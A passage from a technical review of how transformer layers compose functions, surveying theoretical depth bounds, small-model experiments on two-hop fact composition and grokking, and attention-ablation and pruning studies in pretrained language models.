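A chain of induction lookups does compose functions. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, call it the *k-hop* task. From the current letter, find the last earlier occurrence of the same letter and jump to the position right after it. Repeat this $k$ times and report the letter there. The first eleven letters of their example string give these jumps:

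| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |
| Jumps to | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 |

Position 11 holds an "e". The previous "e" is at position 8, so the first hop leads to position 9. The next three lead to 8, 4 and 2, so the four-hop answer is "a".

One might expect four hops to take four rounds of lookup after the labels are in place. Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers suffice, which is four layers for four hops but only six for sixteen. For four hops, a network can work like this:

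1. In layer 1, every position copies the letter before it.
2. In layer 2, every position finds its one-hop target. Position 11 records 9, position 9 records 8, position 8 records 4, and position 4 records 2.
3. In layer 3, every position reads the record at its target. Position 11 now has its two-hop target, 8, and position 8 has its own, which is 2.
4. In layer 4, position 11 reads the record at position 8 and gets 2, its four-hop target.

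The third hop, to position 4, never appears at position 11. The network computes the last two hops at position 8 while it computes the first two at position 11. An experimenter who looked for each intermediate answer at the output position would miss one, even though the network has memorised nothing.

A network that stores functions as lookup tables in its weights can use a similar shortcut, merging neighbouring functions into one table before applying them to a digit. Sanford and colleagues note earlier work showing that transformers can simulate finite-state automata, machines with a fixed set of states, in a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A chain of digit tables is such a machine, with ten states. The conjecture that direct composition needs one layer per function is therefore probably too strong for long chains. The shortcut may also be relevant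 to the second triangle-symmetry network described earlier, whose final answer began to emerge at layer 3. Merging six functions in pairs takes three rounds, so an early answer alone would not prove that the network had memorised it.

Logarithmic depth is probably the best possible for the k-hop task. Sanford and colleagues proved this for long chains and networks of limited width, assuming a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that the number of communication rounds needed to tell one large cycle from two cycles of half the size grows with the logarithm of the size. Their trained networks followed the formula closely, with four layers handling up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to sixteen, the longest chains they tested. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) similarly shows that how far ahead a network can look when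 searching a graph grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Lower bounds for deeper networks

The doubling trick works because positions in the middle of the prompt can compute part of the chain in advance. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that prevents this. Each function after the first takes the previous result and an extra input, and the prompt gives all the extra inputs at the end. The prompt also lists the functions in reverse order of use. In a decoder, the type of transformer in most language models, a position receives information only from earlier positions. The positions that hold the function tables therefore never receive the extra inputs and can't compute their part of the chain in advance.

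Chen and colleagues proved that an $L$-layer decoder cannot compose $L$ functions in this way if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. A decoder with one more layer can do it while staying very small. So can a one-layer decoder that writes out the steps. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, unlike earlier limits for networks with several layers.

Its central idea extends the argument about Grace's message. After each layer, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible tables for the remaining functions that have all produced identical messages to later positions so far. If such a set for the last function remains after all $L$ layers, it contains two tables that require different answers but leave the final position in the same state.

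The bound is very weak for real models. For two layers the exponent is $1/256$. With layers the size of those in GPT-2 small, the prompt would need more than $10^{1000}$ tokens before the theorem ruled anything out. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise treats the bound as conceptual motivation, not a prediction. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the bound to networks that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. It shows that even exponentially many linear attention layers cannot always replace missing full attention layers.

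Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, proved a bound for facts in the weights, which is closer to the 2023 task. The prompt asks something like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and the network has learned who teaches whom. For $k$ such steps, some sets of relations require

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $d$ is now the width of the network. The name comes last, so the network processes all the relations before it reaches "Jennifer". Whatever the final few tokens then receive through attention has to describe the entire chain of relations, and $L$ layers can deliver only so many bits. The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the name. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way in which such dependence would help, but they don't prove that it wouldn't.

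This bound is also far from binding in practice. For a network as wide as GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only when the composition has more than a million steps. The bound establishes a trade-off between depth and width, but it does not rule out a shallow network answering a two-step question.

### Where in the network the steps can fall

In theory, a network that computes $g(f(x))$ with $f(x)$ as an intermediate step must apply $f$ before $g$, but neither step has to be at a particular depth. Suppose a twelve-layer network applies $f$ in one layer and $g$ in another, and the other ten layers add nothing to the residual stream. There are 66 ways to choose the two layers, and the resulting networks all give the same answers. Both steps are in the first half of the network in 15 of them, both are in the second half in another 15, and the steps are in different halves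 in the remaining 36.

Training might favour some of these arrangements, but it needn't favour late ones. When Yao and colleagues patched a network they had trained on four-step questions, changing the second intermediate answer had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3.

When the tables are stored in the weights, composition doesn't theoretically require late attention either. Suppose the first layer of the three-layer construction has three heads, and each copies one function name to position 4, into its own set of coordinates. The MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 3 can then use the first, second and third names, respectively. The network composes three functions in one pass with no attention after layer 1.

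When the tables are in the prompt, attention generally has to act again after an earlier retrieval, because the result determines where to look next. This is the best theoretical argument that later attention has a special role, but "later" means only after the first lookup. By the k-hop formula, two hops take three layers, which in a twelve-layer network could be layers 1 to 3 just as well as layers 10 to 12.

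## Experiments on small models trained to compose

Theory does not settle which layers of a trained network carry out each step of a composition, but experiments on small networks show where the steps occur. The experimenters design the task, so they know which facts and combinations the training data contains. They can also remove or edit parts of the network.

### Two stored facts in one pass

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, twelve heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream on invented facts. The data has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to a random entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. Real-world equivalents would be "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle's birth year is 1964". In the direct format, the two-step question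 that combines these facts is `Barack wife birth-year`, with Michelle as the intermediate answer and 1964 as the final answer.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on every fact on its own, but they built the two-step training questions from only 95% of the facts. Below, *practised* facts are those used in the two-step training questions, and *isolated* facts are the remaining 5%, which appeared only on their own.

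With about seven two-step questions per practised fact, the network fitted its training set after roughly 14,000 training steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen questions about practised facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Training for about 50 times as long raised that accuracy to close to 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump from memorising to generalising *grokking*. The network generalised sooner when the training set had more two-step questions per fact. With 18 per fact, accuracy on unseen questions reached 96.7% before the network had fully fitted the training set.

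This success doesn't contradict the failures that Ramesh and colleagues reported in the direct format, because they tested pairs of functions held out of training. Here almost every pair of relations occurs in training, about seven times on average, and the test combines a familiar pair with a new starting entity. The network still has to compose, because the facts are random and the answers for other entities don't determine the missing answer.

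Wang and colleagues located the two steps by combining unembedding readouts with patching between questions that differed in one token. In the fully trained network, the intermediate answer is readable after layer 5 at the position of the first relation ("wife"). Layers 6 to 8 then combine it with the second relation at the last position. The first step therefore takes place in layers 1 to 5, and the second entirely in the later half of the network.

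The intermediate answer was already readable when grokking began, and its effect on the final answer grew during grokking. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured this in another eight-layer network. While the network was still only memorising, the readout recovered the intermediate answer from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases with practised facts. To test whether the network used this answer, they moved the state it was read from into another question. If the state stands for Michelle, inserting it into a question about someone's employer should produce Michelle's employer. This almost never worked during memorisation. After the network had begun to generalise, it worked mainly at the first relation's position in the middle layers.

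### Blocking late attention, with a single-step control

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, came closest to testing the 2023 claim directly. They trained an eight-layer network on the same kind of data. For two-step questions, they blocked attention from the last position to the position where the intermediate answer forms, in three consecutive layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect.

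As a single-step control, they also blocked attention from "birth-year" to "Michelle" in questions such as `Michelle birth-year`. Accuracy fell significantly when they blocked it in the lower layers but only slightly in layers 6 to 8. Late attention in this network is therefore necessary for composing two facts but nearly unnecessary for recalling one.

However, the experiment shows only that the second fetch happens late, which is a narrower claim than the one from 2023. Zhang and colleagues blocked a single connection and left the rest of the attention intact. The first step also needs attention, from "wife" to "Barack", in the early layers. Blocking that connection in the lower layers would almost certainly have made two-step accuracy collapse too, so the result does not show that late attention matters more to composition than early attention.

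The timing also has a simple explanation. The model can look up a single fact using only the question, but in a two-step question it can't do the second lookup until it has the result of the first step.

### Why isolated facts fail in the second step

Zhang and colleagues sorted the test questions by the kind of fact in each step. They also trained a version in which the first four layers and the last four have the same weights:

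| First fact | Second fact | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| isolated | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| practised | isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

(The shared-weight figures come from their main comparison. In an appendix, they give about 80% for an isolated first fact and 60% for two isolated facts.)

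When layers have separate weights, the network can use an isolated fact in the first step but not in the second, even though it answers correctly when asked for that fact alone. Wang and colleagues tested only questions made of two isolated facts and saw no success after two million training steps. Their explanation is that the lower layers store all the facts, but training only pushes the upper layers to store those that occur as a second step. This fits the theory's prediction that the network needs several copies of a fact.

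Zhang and colleagues found that when the model recalls a single fact, the answer is already present by layer 5, and a linear map from that layer's state predicts the final state almost perfectly. Training on isolated facts therefore teaches the upper layers to pass on an answer rather than look one up. When the researchers trained layers 6 to 8 directly on the isolated facts, by feeding those layers internal states for the entity and the relation, accuracy on the questions the model had been failing improved substantially.

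Ye and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the training data. They removed some facts from the second step of all training questions but kept them in the first step. The network then failed on questions that needed those facts in the second step, but did as well as before on the others. The more often a fact appeared in the second step, the earlier in training the network could use it there.

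The studies disagree about isolated facts in the first step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that models answering without written steps did not generalize to questions in which any part of either step was missing from that position in training. Ye and colleagues found that the network did begin to answer questions with an isolated first fact, but only in a third phase, after it had mastered unseen combinations of practised facts. They attribute this to overlap in the data, where practised facts lead to the same entity as the isolated one. In their account, the practised facts teach the network a common internal state for that entity, and the isolated fact eventually produces that state too. A study with a shorter training run or less overlap in its data could miss this phase.

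A second task in the study by Wang and colleagues helps show what the upper layers lack. The network had to compare an attribute of two entities, for example to decide which of two people is younger. It looked up both values in parallel in layers 1 to 5 and compared them in layers 6 to 8, and this also worked for isolated facts.

Comparing two looked-up values is also a form of composition, since the comparison acts on the results of the lookups. But each attribute has only 20 possible values, which make 400 ordered pairs, and the training set contained about 6,500 comparisons per attribute, so training covered nearly every comparison the upper layers could have to make. Late layers can evidently apply a second step to new intermediate results if they learned that step in training.

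### Sharing weights between the two halves

If the upper layers fail because they lack a copy of the facts, giving both halves of the network the same weights should help. When Wang and colleagues did this, the network learned to combine two isolated facts, though much more slowly than it learned to combine practised ones.

To see how the remedy works, Zhang and colleagues compared the state for the intermediate answer after layer 4 with the ordinary input code for that entity. The cosine similarity was 0.68 in the shared-weight network and 0.35 with separate weights (1 would mean the same direction). The second half of the shared-weight network can thus process Michelle almost as if her name had been in the prompt. The remedy also worked on facts from Wikidata, with 79% accuracy when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

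He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They took networks with shared weights that had already learned to compose and taught them 2,000 new facts. When a new fact came first and an old one second, the networks could answer almost immediately. When the new fact came second, they still formed the right intermediate answer but failed to reach the final one. Sharing weights makes a fact available to both halves of the network in principle, but the networks needed further training, or many more examples, before they could use a new fact in the second step.

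He and colleagues also dispute the idea that grokking is when a network learns to compose. One of their networks learned from sparse data and became reliable only after a million training steps. Another, which also saw the isolated facts in two-step training questions, became reliable within 300,000. The readout showed the same route through an intermediate answer in both. They conclude that the route forms early, for practised facts, and that the long delay comes from connecting the remaining facts to it.

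High accuracy on unseen questions did not guarantee that route either. When He and colleagues added training questions that covered the isolated facts only in the second step, accuracy again rose late, but the readout no longer found the intermediate answer. Failing to find it is weak evidence by itself, but the network also later memorised new facts without learning to combine them with old ones, which supports the conclusion that it was not using that route.

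### When the prompt defines the functions

The networks described so far store their facts in their weights. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a network that instead has to learn each function from an example in the prompt. It has two encoder layers, which process the prompt in both directions, and two decoder layers, which generate the output and can attend to the encoder's results. Each layer has eight heads.

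A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give the example `B S D = pink blue pink`, so the function S returns the colour of its second argument, then the first, then the second again. The answer to `A S B` is therefore blue red blue. The definitions change from prompt to prompt, and the network answered 94% of 2,000 new prompts correctly.

Tang and colleagues traced how it does this, head by head. To produce the first colour, it works as follows:

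| Layer | What attention does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| encoder 1 | links B in the definitions to B in the question | B carries the label "third in the question" |
| encoder 2 | links blue to B | blue carries the label "third in the question" |
| encoder 2 | links the first pink in the example to D and S | pink carries the label "third in the example" |
| decoder 1 | links the start of the output to that pink | the start position carries the label "third" |
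| decoder 2 | finds the colour whose label matches | the output is blue |

The labels describe positions separately from the symbols that fill them. Pink matters only because its letter comes third in the example, and the network then looks for whatever comes third in the question. This separation lets it apply S to arguments it has never seen with S.

To test the account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position labels of A and B in the first encoder layer. The main output head's attention shifted from the correct colour to the swapped one, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Shuffling the labels at random did not cause the same systematic shift.

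The fall was only partial because other heads do similar work. Removing any single head made no significant difference, so someone who removed heads one at a time would have concluded that none is critical. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of circuit in a network with three encoder and three decoder layers.

The two halves of the computation join in the last decoder layer, but this is weaker evidence that late attention carries compositionality than it seems, because the task does not require one step to wait for the other. Rearranging the letters and looking up their colours can happen in either order, as can the permutation and lookup table that Ramesh and colleagues' networks combined in the direct format. The encoder's second layer prepares both sets of labels at once, and the decoder only has to match them.

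*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to do two dependent lookups in the prompt. As in the k-hop construction, the first layer copies the first name in each fact to the position of the second. Skipping every MLP after training barely changed the model's performance. Tang and colleagues left MLPs out of their analysis without testing them, so this result is better evidence than theirs that attention can carry out composition when the tables are in the prompt.

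### What the second of two layers contributes

In very small networks, "later attention" means the second layer. Adhikari's one-layer network with two heads solved a symbolic version of the John-and-Mary task. He also trained a network with two layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. To test how the second head depended on the first, he subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's queries, values or keys, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys.

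The second head therefore uses the first head's output mainly to set what it looks for and what it copies. Without the query path the network fails completely, although guessing between the two names in the prompt would be right half the time. The ablation must therefore push the network towards wrong answers, perhaps by giving the head inputs that never occurred in training. All 60 possible prompts were in the training set, so the experiment does not test generalization.

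Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, compared networks of different sizes in the step-by-step format. Their task consists of chains such as A=100, B=101, C=103, in which B is always one more than A and C is always two more than B. Training shows only fragments of a chain, mixed with unrelated letters. In the test, the network has to write out a full chain after seeing worked examples with other numbers. For chains of depth five and fragments of up to three letters, the results were:

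| Layers | Heads per layer | Letters in the right order | Correct values, given the earlier steps | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.6% | 100% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 77.6% | 100% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 76.8% | 100% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% |

Yin and Wang conclude that composing across fragments takes at least two layers and two heads, the smallest network they tested that did it reliably. Even a network with one layer and one head calculated every value correctly once the earlier steps were written down. The smaller networks failed at choosing the next letter.

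The extra layer helps with that choice. Attention maps from a three-layer network suggest that induction heads across two layers find the matching place in a worked example and copy the letter that follows. The two middle rows of the table differ more than they appear to, because on prompts like those in training, with unrelated letters mixed in, the one-layer network with two heads got the order right 13.8% of the time, against 87.0% for the two-layer network with one head. Later attention thus helps select the next step, and each result reaches the next calculation through the written text.

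Training a model to write its intermediate steps can also remove the need for a second copy of the facts. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) describes a two-layer network that learned to write the intermediate answer and then used the same circuit for both steps. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this kind of training raised accuracy on questions with two isolated facts to nearly 100%.

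### Early specialization in one network, late in another

*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) seems to offer evidence against any general rule about depth. Liu compared causal transformers, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, with masked transformers, which attend to the whole sequence and fill in missing tokens. Both had up to six layers, with four heads per layer. The sequences came from an artificial grammar that expands one symbol into several, then each of those into several more, and so on.

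Liu scored each layer's specialization by how much its attention varies with the tokens' places in the grammar's tree. When the networks had to apply known rules to sequences with different statistics, the first layer scored highest in the causal network and the last layer scored highest in the masked one, both at 0.51. For new combinations of known rules, the masked network's last layer again scored highest, at 0.52. In the causal network, the second layer scored highest, at 0.49, while the first scored 0.24.

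These results suggest that the later half has no special role in causal networks, the kind the 2023 claim is about. But the score describes attention patterns and doesn't measure whether the network depends on them, and Liu acknowledges that establishing causes would require interventions. The tree also has the same shape for every sequence, so a token's position determines its place in it. A head that always attended to the neighbouring token could therefore get a high score without tracking any rule.

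The comparison between the networks is even weaker because they differ in training objective as well as attention, and either could explain the contrast. Liu writes that the two perform comparably on the harder test, but supports this with their specialization scores, both 0.51, rather than with accuracies.

### Later than the midpoint, or later than the first step

In the eight-layer experiments, the second step begins in layer 6, which fits the descriptions "latter half" and "after the first step" equally well. The two descriptions are almost impossible to separate in a network with two or three layers, because any attention that uses an earlier result must be near the end.

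The best way to test whether the later half of a network has a role of its own would be to train networks of different depths on the same facts and check whether the handover stays near the same fraction of the depth. Wang and colleagues trained larger networks but published only their learning curves, which show faster learning and no other change in behaviour.

Some indirect evidence favours "after the first step". Zhang and colleagues trained shared-weight networks with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, and all of them reached nearly 100% on unseen combinations of practised facts. If the four-layer network also works through an intermediate answer, it must have that answer by layer 3, so the first step does not need five layers. Intermediate answers also appear early in Yao and colleagues' four-step network, which suggests the same. The eight-layer networks with separate weights probably use five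 layers for the first step because they have more layers than a two-step task needs.

### From designed tasks to language models

In a designed task, the experimenter knows which answers were absent from the training data, so a correct response to one of those can't be simple recall. The experimenter can also remove a fact from one role and keep it in another, as Ye and colleagues did, to show that the network's failure comes from that gap. Both points are very hard to establish in a language model.

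The experiments also give the models many two-step questions per fact, which ordinary text may not do. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold for grokking at about 5.4 such questions per fact and cite roughly 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. They had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata to reach 7.2 with real facts. A language model trained on sparser data might never form the circuit found in these networks, or might form it only for facts that people often combine.

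*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose models on a very simple two-step question about birth years, without letting them write out intermediate steps. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better than guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text. The study notes that larger models with more training may well do better.

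Small networks can also exploit regularities that language does not have. In the input to Tang and colleagues' network, the function's name always comes second, and accuracy fell to chance when they changed `A S B` to `S A B`. Some simplifications matter less. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name, as real entities often have, the network still generalised, but took longer.

The exact layer numbers are the least likely result to carry over to language models. An eight-layer network trained only on two-step questions can use five layers for one lookup, whereas a language model's layers serve many tasks at once. Adhikari suggests that this is why GPT-2 small uses a long chain of heads for a task that a single layer can solve. The finding that the second step depends on the first is more likely to carry over.

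## Removing attention from the later layers of pretrained language models

If later attention layers carry compositionality, a language model that can compose should lose this ability when its later attention is removed. Researchers can test this without any training by switching off attention in the upper layers of a pretrained model and asking it the same questions again. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) did this with four models and four tasks in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. They were studying how models use earlier tokens, not how they compose, but one of their tasks was adding and subtracting three digits, which involves two steps.

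### Disturbing earlier tokens and skipping attention

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did not directly edit the residual stream at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. From a chosen layer $k$ upward, they changed what its attention could find at the earlier positions, or removed the attention altogether:

| Manipulation | What it does |
|---|---|
| noise | gives every earlier position a random vector at layer $k$, or shuffles the numbers in its real vector, then lets the layers above run normally |
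| freezing | keeps every earlier position in its layer-$k$ state for all the layers above, where the last position can still attend to it |
| swapping | replaces the state of one word with that of another word from a different prompt |
| skipping | removes the attention sublayers above layer $k$, so that only the MLPs run |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested three of the models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, on language tasks. The tasks were to answer 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", answer 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where a paragraph in the prompt contains the answer, and summarise 100 news articles. These models were very poor at arithmetic, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for the sums. Without any manipulation, it solved about 80% of the 110 two-term problems, such as 1+2, and about 50%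 of the 1,210 three-term problems, such as 1+2+3.

On the capitals questions, freezing the earlier tokens over the top half of the network had almost no effect, and noise was harmless over roughly the top 30%. Replacing "Italy" with "France" changed the answer from Rome to Paris in the lower two thirds of the network but had no effect above that, evidently because the information from the country's name had already reached the last position. Skipping attention had much the same effect as shuffling, so the models could work without attention in their top layers.

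The other language tasks gave mixed results. On SQuAD, Llama-2 tolerated freezing from about layer 18 and skipping from about layer 27, and sometimes scored higher than normal. Mistral reached its normal score only when the freeze was limited to the last two layers. In summarisation, Yi matched its normal score under every manipulation of the top layers, but noise clearly hurt the other two models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally.

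Arithmetic did not fit this pattern. Freezing from layer 16 upward was still nearly harmless for both problem lengths, but noise was harmless only in the top tenth of the network, and skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance.

### Why arithmetic collapsed

If the earlier tokens are frozen at layer 16, the last position can still read a digit at layer 25, but only in its layer-16 state. If attention is skipped at layer 25, the last position can't read the digit there at all. If only skipping does harm, the model may still depend on late attention to read earlier tokens, but not on further processing of those tokens. In 3+4+2, for instance, the last position might read the 2 in a late layer, from a state that was ready many layers earlier.

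Even if this is right, it does not show that composition needs late attention, because the single-step control, 3+4, failed along with 3+4+2. Once the model is guessing on single steps, the experiment can't detect any further damage to its ability to combine them. The result also comes from only one model, which got half of the three-term problems wrong before any attention was removed.

The missing digits may not be the cause. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention in every layer because every token matters in a sum. But noise in the top three or so layers did no harm, so those layers were getting nothing essential from earlier tokens. Yet skipping attention led to chance-level accuracy "in all cases", which seems to include skipping it in those layers alone. If so, lost information about the digits can't explain the collapse. Skipping attention also removes what the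 sublayer writes based on the last position's own state, which the MLPs above it have learned to use.

A gentler intervention supports this suspicion. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied Llama-3-8B, which solves 99.4% of sums such as 42+20+15 in the direct format. They left the upper attention sublayers running but restricted what they could read:

- In layers 1 to 15, no token received information about the other numbers. The researchers replaced each token's state after layer 15 with its average over many sums that have the same token in the same place.
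- In layers 16 and 17, the last position could read all the others.
- In layers 18 to 32, the last position could attend only to itself and to the marker that opens every text.

Under these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums it had solved before. It needed to read the numbers in only two layers, one on each side of the network's midpoint.

Blocking attention to the opening marker as well was "devastating". The marker comes first and cannot receive information from later tokens, so it holds nothing about the sum. But attention heads often place much of their weight on it, and when it is blocked that weight has to go elsewhere. Removing attention can therefore ruin arithmetic even when the model loses no information about the numbers. The same thing may not have happened in Llemma, a different and much weaker model, but chance-level accuracy after skipping is poor evidence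 that arithmetic depends on attention moving information between tokens in the later layers.

### Pruning attention sublayers

Engineers have a practical reason to remove attention, since it takes up much of the memory and time that a model needs for long texts. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, gave every attention sublayer an importance score. In the notation used earlier, it is

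$$S_l = 1 - \cos(h_l,\; h_l + a_l),$$

which is close to zero if the sublayer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. They then deleted the sublayers with the lowest scores. Apart from the last few, these were mostly in the deeper layers, so the procedure removes later attention first. The averages below come from multiple-choice tests, eight for the first two models and four for Llama-3:

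| Model | Attention sublayers | Intact | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 67.3 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 68.2 | 68.1 | – | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.6 |

Removing 32 of Llama-3-70B's 80 attention sublayers did not lower its score, and removing 40 lowered it by 1.8 points. Removing MLPs hurt performance much more, with Mistral-7B's average falling from 70.3 to 53.4 after eight were removed. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* similarly reports a drop of only 0.9% after removing a third of the attention sublayers from Llama-2-13B.

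He and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing what to remove from Mistral-7B. The intact model averaged 67.0 on four of the tests. Removing eight attention sublayers at random reduced this to 49.6, but removing the last eight left it at 66.9. Removing twelve at random gave 39.4, and removing the last twelve gave 61.5. The random selections included early sublayers, so on these tests early attention matters far more than late attention. None of the tests isolates two-step questions, however, so late attention could still matter for composition.

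The importance score is weak evidence of what a sublayer does. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, the journal version of the study, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same apparent redundancy in models with random weights, which have not learned anything. They attribute it to sparse attention patterns, token states that resemble one another, and attention outputs that are small compared with the residual stream. A small output can still be decisive, because information such as the name of the next function might take up only a small part of the stream.

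Late attention matters more when the answer depends on a long prompt. The 2024 study gave a version of Llama-2-7B up to 14,000 tokens of labelled examples and asked it to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Average accuracy was 65.6% for the full model, 65.4% with two sublayers removed, 61.4% with four and 48.0% with eight. He and colleagues write that pruning "maintains performance" here, but that is true only of the first two removals. The task requires retrieval rather than composition, because the model has to find relevant examples far back in the prompt.

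They also tested four 7B models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve by writing out the steps. Three showed no significant loss with fewer than eight sublayers removed. The fourth, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned for mathematics, deteriorated quickly.

One of their examples shows how a model can fail when attention sublayers are removed. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. With ten attention sublayers removed, a mathematics version of Mistral still correctly calculated her daily income as $18. With twelve removed, it wrote that 16 − 3 − 3 = 11 and then that 11 × 2 = 22. In the first step, the model replaced the 4 with a 3 and subtracted wrongly, but it still carried the 11 into the second step and doubled it correctly. This is only one example, but it shows why a lower score on multi-step problems need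 not mean that a model has lost the ability to connect steps.

### Where generated answers reveal more damage

Multiple-choice scores can make a pruned model look healthier than it is. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention sublayers or eight MLPs from Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared the two kinds of test:

| Test | Intact | 8 attention sublayers removed | 8 MLPs removed |
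|---|---|---|---|
| five multiple-choice tests (average) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K, multi-step mathematics | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open, short factual questions | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| MBPP, short programs | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Without the attention sublayers, the model did as well as before on multiple choice but worse whenever it had to write the answer. It kept 75% of its score on both multi-step mathematics (GSM8K) and factual recall (NQ-Open), so mathematics did not suffer more than recall. Its programming score collapsed, though it was low to begin with.

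In the same study, removing eight attention sublayers from a related model lowered its score on thirteen document-search tests from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing eight MLPs lowered it only to 56.8, so attention is not always more dispensable than MLPs. But the loss from removing attention was no greater for questions that combine two documents. The score on HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, fell by 11%, compared with 15% on NQ, whose questions usually need only one document.

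He and colleagues explain the gap between the formats by what each demands of the output. In a multiple-choice test, the model makes one comparison between a few options. To write an answer, it has to rank the right token above its whole vocabulary, and do so repeatedly. If $\Delta z$ is the change that pruning makes to the tokens' scores, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, then for small changes

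$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{\text{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}.$$

The left side measures how far the predictions have shifted. Raising every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the predictions, so the shift depends on how unevenly the scores of the likely tokens change. Once the model with attention removed writes a different token from the intact model, that token becomes part of its input and the two models' outputs diverge further. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still solved a simple two-step problem with four attention sublayers removed but produced gibberish with eight, although it performed comparably to the intact model on multiple choice.

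Multi-step problems can look more sensitive to ablation just because their solutions are longer. A model that picks an acceptable token 99% of the time will produce ten acceptable tokens in a row about 90% of the time, but a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time. An ablation that makes every prediction slightly worse will therefore hurt a long written solution more than a one-word answer, whether or not the solution involves composition.

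A failure to write the answer doesn't mean that the model has lost it either. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3-8B differently, by removing half of its individual weights. They selected questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in writing and as multiple choice. The pruned model could answer 12% of these in English, and 39% in Swahili, only as multiple choice. In such cases, the first token of the right answer had typically slipped to third or fourth place in the model's predictions.

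Studies that remove whole layers, covered in the next section, also find that the effect depends on the test. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports far more damage to mathematics and programming than to summarisation. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that multiple-choice scores depended mainly on the earliest layers, while written answers to the same questions also depended on middle and deep layers.

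Song and colleagues also removed single attention heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B, which produced the most striking evidence that late attention carries compositionality. Removing certain heads reduced accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 percentage points, while removing most of the others made little difference. They call the critical ones "reasoning heads". However, they did not test these heads on single-step problems. A head in the last layer affects every token the model writes, so it might be essential for producing any sensible text. The model also writes out its steps on GSM8K, so the head could be vital in each forward pass without combining the steps.

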